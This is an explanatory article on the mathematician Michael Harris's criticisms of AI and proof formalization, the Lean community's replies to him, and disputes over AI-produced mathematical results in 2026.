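# Michael Harris on AI and mathematics: responses and criticisms

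## What does Michael Harris say about AI and mathematics?

Michael Harris is an American number theorist who has been a professor at Columbia University since 2013. He is a persistent critic of how technology companies and some of his own colleagues talk about the future of mathematics. His research belongs to the Langlands program, a network of conjectures connecting questions about whole numbers and equations with the study of symmetry. The National Academy of Sciences lists two proofs as his best-known work. He and Richard Taylor proved the local Langlands conjecture, and the two of them and four other colleagues proved the Sato–Tate conjecture, which describes how the number of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, counted using remainders after division by a prime, varies from one prime to the next.

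In 2015 Harris published *Mathematics without Apologies*, a book about mathematics as a vocation, and in 2021 he started a newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. Its main subject is what he calls the mechanization of mathematics, which covers both the use of machines to check, find or organise mathematics and the institutions and money behind the effort. His four main claims, made in the newsletter and in his essays and talks, are that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, that formal checkability does not define proof, that talk of inevitable progress hides decisions that companies make, and that mathematics is a gift economy, which confidential paid work for AI firms undermines.

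### Formalization and proof assistants

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical argument in a language so exact that a computer program, called a proof assistant, can check every step. In *Mathematics and the formal turn*, Jeremy Avigad (2023) traces it to the early twentieth-century idea that systems with precise grammars and rules of use can represent mathematical definitions and proofs.

Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper the proof is one line: write the numbers as 2k and 2m, and their sum is 2(k + m). A proof assistant needs more. Someone must first define "even", say as "equal to 2k for some whole number k", so that the theorem becomes:

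∀a ∀b [ (∃k: a = 2k) and (∃m: b = 2m) → ∃n: a + b = 2n ]

In words, if a and b are each twice some whole number, so is a + b. The proof takes k and m from the two assumptions, uses k + m as the required n, replaces a + b with 2k + 2m, and applies the distributive law to get 2(k + m). The program accepts a step only if a rule of the system allows it. Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most, has a library of results that have already passed this check, so nobody has to prove the distributive law again. Autoformalization is the same rewriting done by an AI system instead of a person.

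Formalizing research mathematics can take enormous labour. Harris gives an example in "Knowledge Collapse", his June 2026 Boston Review essay. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, reliant on a very large computer calculation, that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest packing of equal spheres. The journal's referees ran out of energy before they could certify it. Hales launched a project called Flyspeck in 2003 to formalize the proof, and his team finished in 2014. Harris adds that nobody claimed the formalization had made anyone wiser.

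### Understanding as the aim

Harris's (2026) first claim in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* is that the primary goal of mathematics "is to expand human understanding". He means helping people understand why a result is true, not only that it is true.

Harris gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote the Boston Review essay. In his view, extensive computer calculations had by then provided evidence as good as a proof for any commercial purpose. Harris says mathematicians kept looking for a proof because they wanted a reason. If the primes followed some hidden pattern, mathematicians would want to know why, and if they do not, there is a reason for that too.

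He interprets the old dispute over the Four Color Theorem similarly. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used some 1,200 hours of computing to show that four colours suffice for any map. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall complained that nobody can gain personal understanding from an argument "hidden away in a box", and Harris considers this the main issue. *Mathematicians challenged by machines* (2022), his earlier history of the episode, also records worry about whether the computer had got it right.

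Harris admits that he has no definition of understanding. He reviews several recent proposals by philosophers and finds no two alike. One equates understanding with the abilities that allow successful reasoning. By that definition, a machine that reasons well enough might qualify. He concedes that a reader's view of AI mathematicians may depend on which philosopher the reader prefers. His claim therefore has to rest on the word "human". Harris (2021) had already emphasized the human element in his talk *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, where he located the value of mathematics in its being "a way of being human". "Unaccompanied" here means without a machine's seal of approval.

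### The Central Dogma

In the 2021 talk, Harris also argues against a view of proof that he calls the Central Dogma of mathematical formalism. On this view, a proof is a sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, and a theorem is the last formula in such a sequence. An ordinary journal proof counts as a proof because somebody could, in principle, turn it into such a sequence. Harris quotes his target, a 2020 article in which Avigad held that a claim in ordinary mathematical language counts as a theorem "if and only if" someone could derive its translation in a formal system.

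Harris objects that mathematicians judge proofs by their beauty, by how much they guide understanding and by their influence on later work. Mathematicians also want proofs to be valid, but he thinks validity is almost always routine. He also raises the question of what makes two proofs the same. He suggests that ten specialists writing out Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a chain of deductions would produce ten different texts, each of which its writer would call Wiles's proof. He prefers to think of a published proof as the start of an open-ended dialogue. He proposes that the goal of mathematics is to convert rigorous proofs into heuristics, the informal sense of what ought to be true and why, which mathematicians then use to find further proofs.

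He also dislikes where the picture leads. If mathematics consists of producing valid sequences of formulas, nothing in the description requires a person.

These objections weaken the Dogma less than they weaken a stronger doctrine often held with it, that a proof is a particular formal text. Ten versions of Wiles's proof show that no single formal text *is* the proof, but not that a correct proof could lack a formal counterpart. Harris himself hopes that a good proof will be valid in something close to the formal sense. Someone could accept Avigad's "if and only if" as an account of correctness and still agree with Harris about what proofs are for.

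In *Replies to my fan mail*, an early 2022 newsletter post answering Lean users who had objected to his essays, Harris distinguished between formalism as a personal value and formalism as a "point of view". He accepted that people may find formalizing enlightening or fun, writing that "your pleasures are none of my business". He objected to the view that mathematicians who decline to formalize are simply wrong and will some day have to comply.

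### The argument from Go

In "Knowledge Collapse" Harris puts formal logic to work himself, on an argument that he reports hearing in various versions among mathematicians. It runs roughly like this:

1. People said that no AI could ever master Go.
2. An AI, DeepMind's AlphaZero, mastered Go.
3. Go is a game.
4. Mathematics is a game too.
5. So AI will master mathematics.

A formalist tests whether the conclusion follows by ignoring what the terms mean. S(x, y) stands for "x masters y", g for Go, m for mathematics and Γ for the set of games. Line 1 is only a report of what people said. The remaining premises are S(AlphaZero, g), g ∈ Γ and m ∈ Γ, and the conclusion is that some AI b exists with S(b, m). Nothing in the premises connects S with m, and as Harris points out, m could just as well stand for "monkey" or "Manitoba".

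The same form of argument leads to the conclusion that a horse will jump the Atlantic: people said no horse could jump the brook, a horse jumped it, and the brook and the Atlantic are both bodies of water. The premises can all be true, but the conclusion is absurd. Both arguments lack the premise that success with one member of the class brings success with every other. Adding "if some AI masters one game, some AI will master them all" makes the argument about mathematics valid, but somebody then has to defend that premise as well as line 4, which Harris calls dubious. Mathematicians do describe their work as playing, but they mean that they enjoy it, not that it has fixed rules and a winner.

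Harris has shown that the argument is invalid, but its conclusion, that AI will master mathematics, may be true for other reasons. Most people who repeat the argument also do not intend it as a strict deduction. If it is read as a remark about track records (the sceptics were wrong about Go, so trust them less about mathematics), it is ordinary inductive reasoning, and testing its logical form cannot settle how strong it is.

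### Who decides

Harris's third claim is that the word "will" in arguments like that one makes technology sound as if it advances on its own. His best-known example comes from Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and probably the most influential mathematician to take up these tools. In an article for the January 2025 *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Tao discussed handing pages of calculation to an automated procedure and saw no reason why this would not be "achievable as technology advances". In *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, a newsletter post of December 2024, Harris objected to the last three words, saying Tao wrote "as if the technology were a self-driving tank or bulldozer". Harris argued that people in the "boardrooms and laboratories of Silicon Valley" decide what to build, and that they want a return on investment.

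In the same post, Harris grants that Tao makes "a pretty good case" that the tools are useful. He also notes that Tao, in a London lecture, had acknowledged that universities cannot match industry's resources and had suggested public funding for smaller models. Harris's criticism is therefore narrow. Tao's forecast of what will be feasible can be correct whoever makes the decisions, but Harris objects that such statements leave out the people making them, because a mathematician who thinks of the technology as beyond human control will not ask who is paying for it or whether to refuse it.

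In the 2021 talk, Harris gives an everyday example of the kind of decision he means. Mathematicians used to give their manuscripts to professional technical typists. Now they typeset their own papers in LaTeX, and the typists' job has gone. Harris attributes the change to publishers, with the leaders of the profession acquiescing, and he can imagine formalization becoming compulsory in the same way. In the abstract of his 2024 article in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values*, he extends the complaint to the whole profession, saying that mathematicians contemplate a mechanical future for their subject while ignoring the debates about technology in the society around them.

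Harris made the point again in August 2026 in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, written after the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. He described his frustration at hearing speakers there treat AI as a natural phenomenon. He had wondered about stipulating that nobody may formalize his future papers. He knew he could not enforce this, and wanted only to show that "human decisions about the future of mathematics are at least conceivable".

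### The gift economy and the Handshake offer

Harris's fourth claim, made in the Boston Review essay, is that mathematics is a rare surviving example of unalienated labour. The phrase comes from the Marxist tradition, in which labour is alienated when the product and purpose of the work belong to someone other than the worker. Harris writes that mathematicians do mathematics because they like it, and that they give the results away. Proofs, diagrams and definitions have to be free for anyone to use, he says, "otherwise they don't count as mathematics".

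Harris contrasts this with an email his department received in late January 2026. A company called Handshake AI was offering senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour to help train an AI model to read, interpret and summarise scientific papers. The work would take about ten hours a week, which Harris calculates would pay $1,850 to $4,000. He compares it with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks such as tagging images, where workers have earned less than $2 an hour. The professor would earn a hundred or two hundred times as much, but in both cases the product would belong to the firm that commissioned it.

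Part of this is inference, since the email as Harris prints it contains no terms on ownership or secrecy, and he says only that the client's identity is "presumably" withheld from the experts. He had stronger evidence for his worry about secrecy in 2022. In *Replies to my fan mail* he wrote that he would gladly use deep learning, the technique behind current AI, for one project of his own on the representations of Lie groups. Then he learned that a colleague who shared his reservations about such collaborations could not say so publicly because of a non-disclosure agreement with a Silicon Valley company. For Harris, this ruled out working with Google "or its neighbors".

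The gift economy doesn't describe all mathematics, since companies and intelligence agencies have long paid for mathematics that they keep to themselves. It works better as a norm, and Harris's phrase "don't count" suggests that he means it as one. On that reading, a salary is harmless, but contracts do damage when they stop mathematicians from sharing what they learn or saying what they think.

### Why "collapse"?

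Harris borrows his title from a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. In their model, heavy reliance on AI agents can lead in the long run to an outcome in which "all human knowledge is ultimately destroyed". Harris does not try to show that the model fits mathematics. He turns instead to a problem he considers more immediate, which is that language models produce plausible papers in greater numbers than referees can check. One proposed remedy is to require a formalized version with every submission, but Harris asks how anyone knows that the formal version means the same as the readable one.

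The even-number example shows that the difficulty is real. Suppose someone mistypes 2k as 3k in the definition and everywhere else. The proof still works, and the computer correctly certifies a theorem about multiples of three under the name "even", which only a person who reads the definition will notice.

Harris sees a subtler danger in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research problems for AI systems. One of its organisers, Andrew Blumberg, told him that colleagues give a human author, who has a reputation to lose, the benefit of the doubt, whereas machines can produce wrong proofs endlessly. Harris concludes that understanding needs a shared culture and that replacing that culture with a commercial substitute would itself be a collapse. This goes well beyond Blumberg's remark, which is about trust and the effort of checking. Proof assistants help with that, as Harris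 acknowledges when he says that they reject hallucinations.

### What he does not claim

The science writer John Horgan (2023) reported in *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* that Harris "isn't opposed to the mechanization of mathematics per se", and Harris's own writing supports this. *Mathematicians challenged by machines* is largely a friendly history of computing in number theory. In the early 1960s, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used one of the first computers at Cambridge to arrive at a conjecture about the rational solutions of cubic equations. Harris credits the computer with opening one of the most fertile research areas of the next sixty years. Mikio Sato reportedly also used computer data to find the Sato–Tate conjecture, which John Tate reached by theory and Harris later helped to prove.

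Harris accepts formal verification for software, where errors can do real harm, and repeats the point in a footnote to *Mathematics is not rational, really!*. But in the same post he calls formalizing research mathematics "(almost always) stultifying and a waste of time". He also approves of small-scale, non-commercial AI. "Knowledge Collapse" ends with praise for one project supported by Swiss public funds and another that needed only a hundred lines of machine-learning code and a laptop.

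None of the four claims is a prediction that machines will fail to prove theorems. Harris expected AI companies to make new announcements every month after his essay appeared, and he warned readers that the essay would soon be out of date.

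## How did mathematicians who formalize proofs answer him?

Mathematicians who use Lean have a public forum on the chat software Zulip. On 4 August 2021 one of them posted a link to a Silicon Reckoner piece about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a theorem by Dustin Clausen and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. A dispute about Harris followed. Another began in January 2022 over his essay on the Central Dogma, the view that an argument is a proof only if someone could turn it into a machine-checkable one. Both disputes are in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, in a thread that began in 2019. Harris discovered them late and answered in *Replies to my fan mail*.

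### Fun and fear

Patrick Massot, a topologist and a leading Lean user, read the August post as an attack on people who formalize mathematics without enjoying it. He called these people "imaginary opponents" and said that Harris's writing on the subject was becoming "a recurring joke". He said that more speakers had mentioned fun at that year's meeting of Lean users than at any traditional mathematics conference he had attended.

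Harris replied that Massot had not read to the end of the post. Its last paragraph objected only to hiring actual machines as colleagues if the machines do not enjoy their work. He added that 26 days after Massot's comment, which he had not yet seen, he had written of "reliable reports" that formalizing is fun. Harris has the stronger argument here. Marc Huisinga, another critic on the forum, had noticed at the time that the post praised the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, a prominent Lean enthusiast, as someone who "gets it".

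Jason Rute, who follows AI work on theorem proving, found Harris's posts long and hard to follow but took the worry behind them seriously. When Massot wrote that Harris had no evidence that proof assistants would make mathematics less fun, "only his fantasies", Rute replied that the fear was not unrealistic. He wrote that formalizing is fun while it is new, optional and separate from discovering the proof. He added that if journals came to require it, as they do LaTeX, mathematicians in some fields, such as probability theory, could find it painful.

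That December Massot circulated his own essay in favour of formalization. In *Why formalize mathematics*, the forum thread about the essay, he told colleagues that he had aimed a sentence about fear at Harris but left out the name because he did not want to "advertise his non-sense ramblings" (Massot 2021). Scott Morrison, another Lean developer, warned him that people do not like being told they are frightened.

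Harris denied that he feared formalization and wrote that the best word for his reaction was "boredom". He had not programmed since before he left Brandeis University in 1994, and he expected that finishing a program would give him about as much satisfaction as weeding his garden, without the fresh air. He did admit to concern about the power of the companies that invest most in AI.

Boredom is a fair answer to Massot, but it doesn't address Rute's point about compulsion, because a person can find a tool boring and still worry that journals will insist on it. Harris had begun the abstract of his January 2021 talk with that worry, saying that some colleagues were "already cheerfully predicting" that machine verification would become obligatory.

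### Speaking for other mathematicians

Harris wrote, in bold, that pure mathematicians value their work for a kind of understanding "not determined by the logic of the market". Filippo Nuccio, who took part in the forum discussion, objected that he was a mathematician too and that his own attitude to the market was different.

Harris admitted that he had no right to speak for all mathematicians. He wrote that eleven months before Nuccio's complaint he had called the sentence an "abusive and rather underhanded" definition of a pure mathematician. He explained that he had let a writer for Quanta magazine quote him on the condition that the sentence be included, and that the writer had agreed but the magazine had then cut it. He added that he still could not see how Nuccio's position differed from his. After this concession, Harris can no longer present his claim that mathematics aims at understanding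 as a report of what mathematicians think, and has to argue for it as a value.

Another of Nuccio's objections got no answer. Harris had written that Scholze "clearly expressed an intention" to reserve formalization for exceptional cases. Nuccio had seen no such intention and wondered whether Harris had asked Scholze, who was reading the forum and expected to meet Harris at a conference that month.

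Harris also misreported Nuccio. Nuccio had said on the forum that he often imagined a world in which some kind of formalization becomes necessary, and that he found it "very nice". He added that the change should not be sudden and that each community must find it natural first. In Harris's retelling, Nuccio likes to imagine "some nameless authority enforcing compliance". Nuccio had not mentioned any authority, and Harris left out his conditions.

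### Formalists and formalizers

The January 2022 essay on Silicon Reckoner had at least one partial defender on the forum. Anne Baanen read it as arguing that formalism is an ideology that another could replace, and joked that the Lean community's reaction proved it. But Baanen thought Harris had overlooked that "you can be a formalizer without being a formalist." Someone who writes proofs in Lean need not share the formalist's philosophical view about what a proof is. Many people on the forum wrote Lean for pleasure and held no such view.

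Harris agreed that the distinction was correct and that his phrase "Central Dogma of mathematical formalism" collapses it, "perhaps abusively". He said he couldn't think of a snappy title that avoided the problem.

Baanen also asked what was new. L. E. J. Brouwer fought David Hilbert over formalism in the early twentieth century, and Baanen could imagine Brouwer writing much the same essay. Harris answered that Brouwer and Hilbert were responding to a perceived crisis that involved the profession's central figures, whereas formalization in 2022 concerned few mathematicians.

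Huisinga complained that Harris was attacking a straw man in his criticism of formalizers. He said that some people did hold a hard formalist position or want AI to do mathematics, but that the community in general did not. Harris replied in a footnote, "Who said they were?", meaning that he had never called these views general. Massot, who said in the same conversation that he had not read the essay, went further and wrote that Harris "knows very well that the ideas he is attacking do not exist".

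Other messages on the forum contradict Massot. Besides Huisinga's admission, Joe Hendrix reported hearing researchers in formal methods (the use of logic to specify and verify software) express disdain for results that nobody had formally verified. He described them as a vocal minority, usually younger. So Harris was attacking a position that some people held, though the word "Central" made it sound more common among formalizers than anyone had shown. Harris accepted that nobody in the chat was arguing for compulsion.

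His other defence was that the newsletter "is not about you". He said he was writing against a caricature of mathematics that persists among humanities scholars, and against the promoters and journalists who reinforce it. This helps explain why Lean users did not recognise themselves in what he wrote. The defence is less convincing for the Central Dogma essay, which took its main quotation from Jeremy Avigad, a member of their community.

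### Logic and persuasion

A computer scientist who posted as "Mac" thought Harris was confusing logical argument with rhetoric. Mac wrote that people may have to be persuaded of first principles, but the hope is that the rest of mathematics follows from them objectively. Harris called this an old and commendable hope but said that no coherent account of the separation exists. He pointed to Scholze, who had written that he cares most about definitions and that one had taken him years to get right. Harris said that writing a definition is a creative act and that accepting it is a social process.

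Buzzard, who called himself a formalist, gave Harris some support on this point. He wrote that if no referee properly reads section 4 of a paper, because it is technical and they are busy, then perhaps "rhetorical consensus" is what happens in practice. Vincent Beffara, another forum member, described a published proof as an attempt to convince readers that a full proof exists somewhere. He said that nobody could write out the full proof in practice, but that this was becoming less and less true.

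Harris's claim is too strong. Once people have fixed the axioms, rules and definitions, Lean can check whether a step follows without persuading anyone. Persuasion comes in earlier, when people choose the definitions and judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Scholze's remark about definitions concerns that earlier stage, so it doesn't show that checking steps is rhetorical too.

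### "Militant"

Avigad's complaint was more personal. Harris had called one of Avigad's sentences a "militant but unsubstantiated attempt to ventriloquize mathematics". Avigad wrote that he was "somewhat taken aback" and asked people to read at least the first section of the paper before judging.

In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2020) begins from the common view that a proof is correct because a formal derivation exists. He asks how mathematicians could reliably meet this standard when formal derivations are complex, fragile and quite different from informal proofs, and he answers by describing the strategies they use. The philosopher Brendan Larvor, in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, calls the argument "novel and insightful" and says that Avigad presents it as part of a defence of the common view. "Militant" is an odd word for this, and "unsubstantiated"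 is unfair to the paper, although Harris could still say that explaining how mathematicians meet a standard does not prove that it defines correctness.

Harris apologized if he had given offence but did not withdraw the words. He said each had a precise meaning for him and promised to justify them in a long review of Avigad's work, in four weeks if possible. It is unclear whether he published it.

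Harris refused to apologize for his remarks about Charles Hoskinson, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had funded a centre for formal mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, where Avigad works. He trusted Avigad to do what he could for academic standards, but doubted that Hoskinson would welcome criticism from people working in a centre named after him.

### Insults and defenders

Buzzard had drawn attention on Twitter to the January essay. He told the forum that Harris was a good friend and a respected number theorist, and that one of his points deserved notice, namely that today's formal proofs may no longer compile in twenty years because the software will have changed. Massot replied that people should have the right "to slowly decline in the shadow". He compared Harris with the late Michael Atiyah, a great mathematician who in his last years announced a proof that experts did not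 believe. Scholze rejected the comparison and wrote that Harris was "still alive and kicking in his mathematics", though Harris had always had a taste for philosophical considerations that could be hard to follow.

Harris thanked both men for defending him "from the diagnosis of dementia". He was harsh in return, diagnosing Massot with "Selective Reading Syndrome", calling some participants "borderline sociopathic", and suggesting that their anger came from frustration at how little most mathematicians cared about formalization. He also floated the theory that people uncomfortable with natural language take refuge in symbolic logic, "where theorems go to die", though he said in a footnote that he did not quite believe it but had enjoyed writing it. The theory answers none of the objections, and readers would learn little from it about his argument with Avigad.

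### Does the case against formal proof also count against rigour?

In 2025 Harris published a guest post by the philosopher James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson, based on a paper of theirs. They say that ordinary proofs have formal counterparts because logicians built a successful mathematical theory of how mathematicians argue. This reverses the standard view, on which an ordinary proof is correct because it describes or encodes a formal one. On their account, logic is a model of mathematical practice, and logicians should revise the model where the two differ.

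The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in the comments on Silicon Reckoner. Weatherall and Wolfson had used examples from Henri Poincaré and Solomon Lefschetz, whose arguments were valuable although nobody had formalized them. Davis pointed out that these arguments were also unrigorous and sometimes flawed, so he thought every argument against the importance of formal proof applied equally to rigorous proof, which has been an ideal of mathematics at least since Karl Weierstrass in the nineteenth century. He said Weatherall and Wolfson should explain why rigour is critical and formalization unnecessary, unless they wanted to give up rigour, in which case they should say so.

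Davis also thought that few enthusiasts for verification hold the standard view as the two men had described it. He preferred a weaker version, that anyone can convert any rigorous proof into a formal one with enough effort.

Wolfson disputed even this version. Let R be the set of rigorous proofs and F the set of arguments that someone could write out in the formal systems known today. Davis's claim is then

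R ⊆ F.

Wolfson knew of no counterexample. But if mathematicians one day accepted a proof r that lay in R and outside F, he expected that logicians would be excited and would look for a new system that could handle r, enlarging F to a set F′. The original claim, R ⊆ F, would still have been false. It could be defended by taking "formal" to mean "formal in some system, including systems not yet invented", but then no proof could ever count against it, and it would have very little content. Wolfson compared the case with physics, where the Dirac delta function was useful before it had a rigorous treatment, and the lack of one was a problem for mathematics to solve, not for physics.

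This is a good argument against defining a proof as something that can be formalized. But Davis had claimed only that today's rigorous proofs can be formalized, and the argument gives no reason to doubt that.

In his reply on rigour, Wolfson used another reader's example, the infinite sums that Leonhard Euler evaluated and that Weierstrass's methods later made rigorous. Wolfson argued that mathematicians recognise rigour in hindsight. Augustin-Louis Cauchy surely thought his arguments were rigorous, but others later found the gaps by understanding continuity better, with new methods that were only partly formal.

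The history shows that rigour can improve without a proof assistant. But it doesn't give the reason Davis asked for, because Weierstrass's precise definitions were a step towards the kind of proof a machine can check. Wolfson ended up close to his critic's position, saying that mathematicians would surely want tools that made the literature more reliable without sacrificing what they value.

Harris joined in by defining "machine", which he admitted was long overdue because he had written about mechanization for four years without doing so. He first proposed that a machine is "a device for eliminating ambiguity", then replaced "ambiguity" with "freedom". By this definition Lean is a machine, and so is the *Éléments de mathématique*, the austere textbook series by the French group that wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki. Harris added that no machine removes all freedom, since someone could reprogram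 Lean to accept any sequence of formulas containing the word "elephant". He agreed that there are good reasons to give up that freedom, or the freedom to change what "equivalence relation" means in the middle of a sentence. He wanted to turn the discussion of rigour into one about human freedom.

One reader answered that a washing machine expands the freedom of anyone who would otherwise wash clothes by hand. Definitions do something similar. A fixed meaning for "equivalence relation" stops a writer from changing it halfway through, but it also lets strangers build on the result. Harris's definition doesn't separate restrictions worth accepting from those worth resisting. It also helps Davis's argument. Bourbaki's books are rigorous prose, not computer code, so if they count as a machine, then rigour and formalization both eliminate ambiguity and differ only in degree.

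### Forbidding formalization

In July 2026, Harris told Thomas Hales, the leader of the Flyspeck project, about his idea of forbidding the formalization of his future papers. The only source for Hales's reply is Harris's account in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*. According to that account, Hales called him irresponsible and said his example would eventually license industry to build bridges that collapse and aeroplanes that crash. Hales did not have time to explain how one would lead to the other.

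Hales later explained that he had not meant literal bridges and aeroplanes, and mentioned notorious software bugs that had caused disasters or could have done so. Harris already accepts formal verification for software, so the two men disagree less than their first exchange suggested. But Hales did not explain how one number theorist's refusal would make programmers more careless. Harris, in turn, said he was "thoroughly convinced" that the future of formalized mathematics lies in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but he did not show how formalizing a paper on number theory would contribute to either.

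Readers of Silicon Reckoner objected to the ban on other grounds. One wrote that formalizing is "merely re-writing the result in a different language", one that a computer understands better, and could not see why anyone would forbid it unless they thought it was black magic. Harris drew a comparison with poets and the translation of their work. The reader replied that a poem depends on its form, whereas in mathematics only the content matters, and that a ban on restating results would also stop people from presenting them in lectures. Harris conceded that the two cases differ, but said both were a matter of "respecting one person's wishes". Another reader asked what would happen if an AI tool formalized his work without any human intending it.

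A formal version of a proof doesn't make the original paper any worse. If it loses what Harris values in a proof, that is a reason not to read it. The ban also fits badly with his own account of mathematics as a gift economy, in which results have to be free for anyone to use. As a personal request it is harmless, and he may have meant it only as a request, since he never expected to enforce it.

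The mathematical physicist John Baez shares Harris's reluctance to formalize. He wrote on Mastodon, as johncarlosbaez, that he does not want to formalize any of his work, partly because formalization tends to impose consensus and partly because he finds it boring. He was describing how he spends his own time, and did not ask others to refrain from formalizing his papers.

### Massot turns on the AI companies

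By then Massot had an opponent of his own. In 2024 a group of mathematicians began formalizing Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest sphere packing in eight dimensions. They wrote a detailed blueprint and translated it into Lean piece by piece. Then Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math Inc, completed the formalization. AIhub's *Maryna Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) presents Gauss's work as help with intermediate steps that sped up the project.

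The mathematician David Bessis describes it very differently in an essay excerpted on Tildes, a link-sharing site. He says Math Inc joined a collective effort, used its insights, went silent, and then made a spectacular announcement. The result was about 200,000 lines of code that nobody had audited. Lean's main library, Mathlib, consists of definitions and lemmas that people have organized for reuse, and Bessis says Math Inc's proof offers nothing comparable. Somebody could still clean it up, but few people have a reason to do so now that the credit for being first is gone.

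John Baez (2026) quoted Massot's reaction in *AI and formalization*, a forum post of 29 May. Massot wrote that AI companies, "and especially MathInc", would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland", and that mathematicians would never get the "improved understanding and accessibility" they had expected from formalization. He advised young people to work on less shiny projects.

In *This year's NASEM meeting*, a July 2026 post on Silicon Reckoner, Harris wrote that he and Massot still disagreed strongly, including about whether Harris was losing his mind, but that he was "heartened" to see Massot holding to the core values of mathematics. He also praised Avigad, who, according to the New York Times, had told Math Inc's chief executive, Jesse Han, that the company's behaviour "wasn't good for anybody". Han blamed formalizers' hostile response on "fear and Ludditivism", the same explanation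 Massot had once given for Harris's doubts.

Massot has moved closer to Harris's view of the companies. He was already closer to Harris on the aim of mathematics. In August 2021 he told the forum that Lean proofs would one day be much easier to read than traditional ones, and that December he disliked the label "computer verified mathematics" because it put too much emphasis on correctness. He wanted understanding all along and expected formalization to provide it. Harris has never expected that, and he would hardly feel the loss Massot describes.

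Not all formalizers share Massot's alarm. In *sloplib*, a forum thread from February, Buzzard (2026) reported that most of Mathlib's maintainers were "kind of horrified" at the idea of letting AI write the library, and asked what exactly the problem was. He needed many facts about elliptic curves for his project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and progress was slow. He thought AI tools could probably supply some of them already, though in very poorly written code with proofs ten times too long.

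## Have AI's results refuted him or changed his mind?

Most of the results that might test Harris's views arrived between February and November 2026. They have not refuted his account of what mathematics is for, but they have made formalization far more important than he suggested in 2022 and cast doubt on one of his explanations for AI systems' mathematical ability.

### His own benchmark

AI companies measure their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed scoring method. Harris wrote his own in 2025, publishing the first two questions on 23 April and the full list on 26 July.

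In *More thoughts on benchmarks*, which followed in August, he complained that some colleagues were designing benchmarks "to industry specifications" instead of ones that, like his own, had intrinsic interest for mathematics. When he asked them why, one said it was to see "how the sausage is made". Another compared the arrival of AI to a bulldozer and thought it better to sit on top than stand in its path. Harris, who had used the same image against Tao eight months earlier, called this attitude "progressive defeatism".

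The problems that AI systems solved in 2026 came mostly from other people's lists, so they don't show how a system would do on Harris's. To find out, someone would have to give an AI system his questions and have mathematicians judge the answers.

### Results from February to August 2026

In the Boston Review, Harris discussed the year's early results. In February OpenAI and Google DeepMind each claimed to have solved most of First Proof's ten research problems. The organisers criticised both for lacking transparency and said that DeepMind had broken the rules with "undisclosed human guidance". In March Aletheia, a DeepMind project, proved a theorem in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Harris called the theorem interesting. He was less impressed by the claim that the system had worked alone, since twenty-eight people had signed the article introducing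 it and the details of its training were a commercial secret.

In late May an OpenAI system found a counterexample to a conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about unit distances. Place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart, and call the number of such pairs u(n). A square grid with unit spacing gives just under 2n. Erdős knew of slightly better arrangements and conjectured that nothing does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0,

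u(n) < n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

Refuting Erdős's unit distance conjecture requires finding a fixed ε > 0 and arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Harris thought the result arguably less interesting than Aletheia's theorem. He attributed its fame to the Erdős name and to OpenAI's publicity before a planned stock-market flotation.

OpenAI announced ten more results in August. Its president, Greg Brockman, told the business channel CNBC that $2,000 of computing had solved ten problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Harris shared a summary of the interview with his readers. According to the summary, OpenAI had published Lean certificates that anyone could check, and the $2,000 did not cover the people who prepared the manuscript.

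### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere after a finite time, which they call a blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had found a blowup. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 autonomous AI agents running on a model the public could not use. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the solution as a vortex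 that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had made significant progress on the problem in August. He alleged that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish, and that staff there then finished the work with a single prompt. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI denied all the allegations. An earlier Scientific American story quoted Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI sent the prompt only after it had received information about his work. He said he learned during two calls with OpenAI on 6 September that an internal model had a proof.

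Another complaint was about missing citations. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), a collection of posts about the affair, notes that OpenAI's announcement on X did not name Buckmaster and Alpöge, or Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme had opened the route. This complaint is about the X post, and OpenAI published a separate write-up.

Five days before the announcement, Tao had used Navier–Stokes as an example of how an AI solution could harm a field. In his scenario, as eChai summarises it, a company uses enormous computing power to run the whole search in private. The company technically solves the problem, but mathematics gains almost nothing. OpenAI did release its proof, so the scenario only partly matches what happened.

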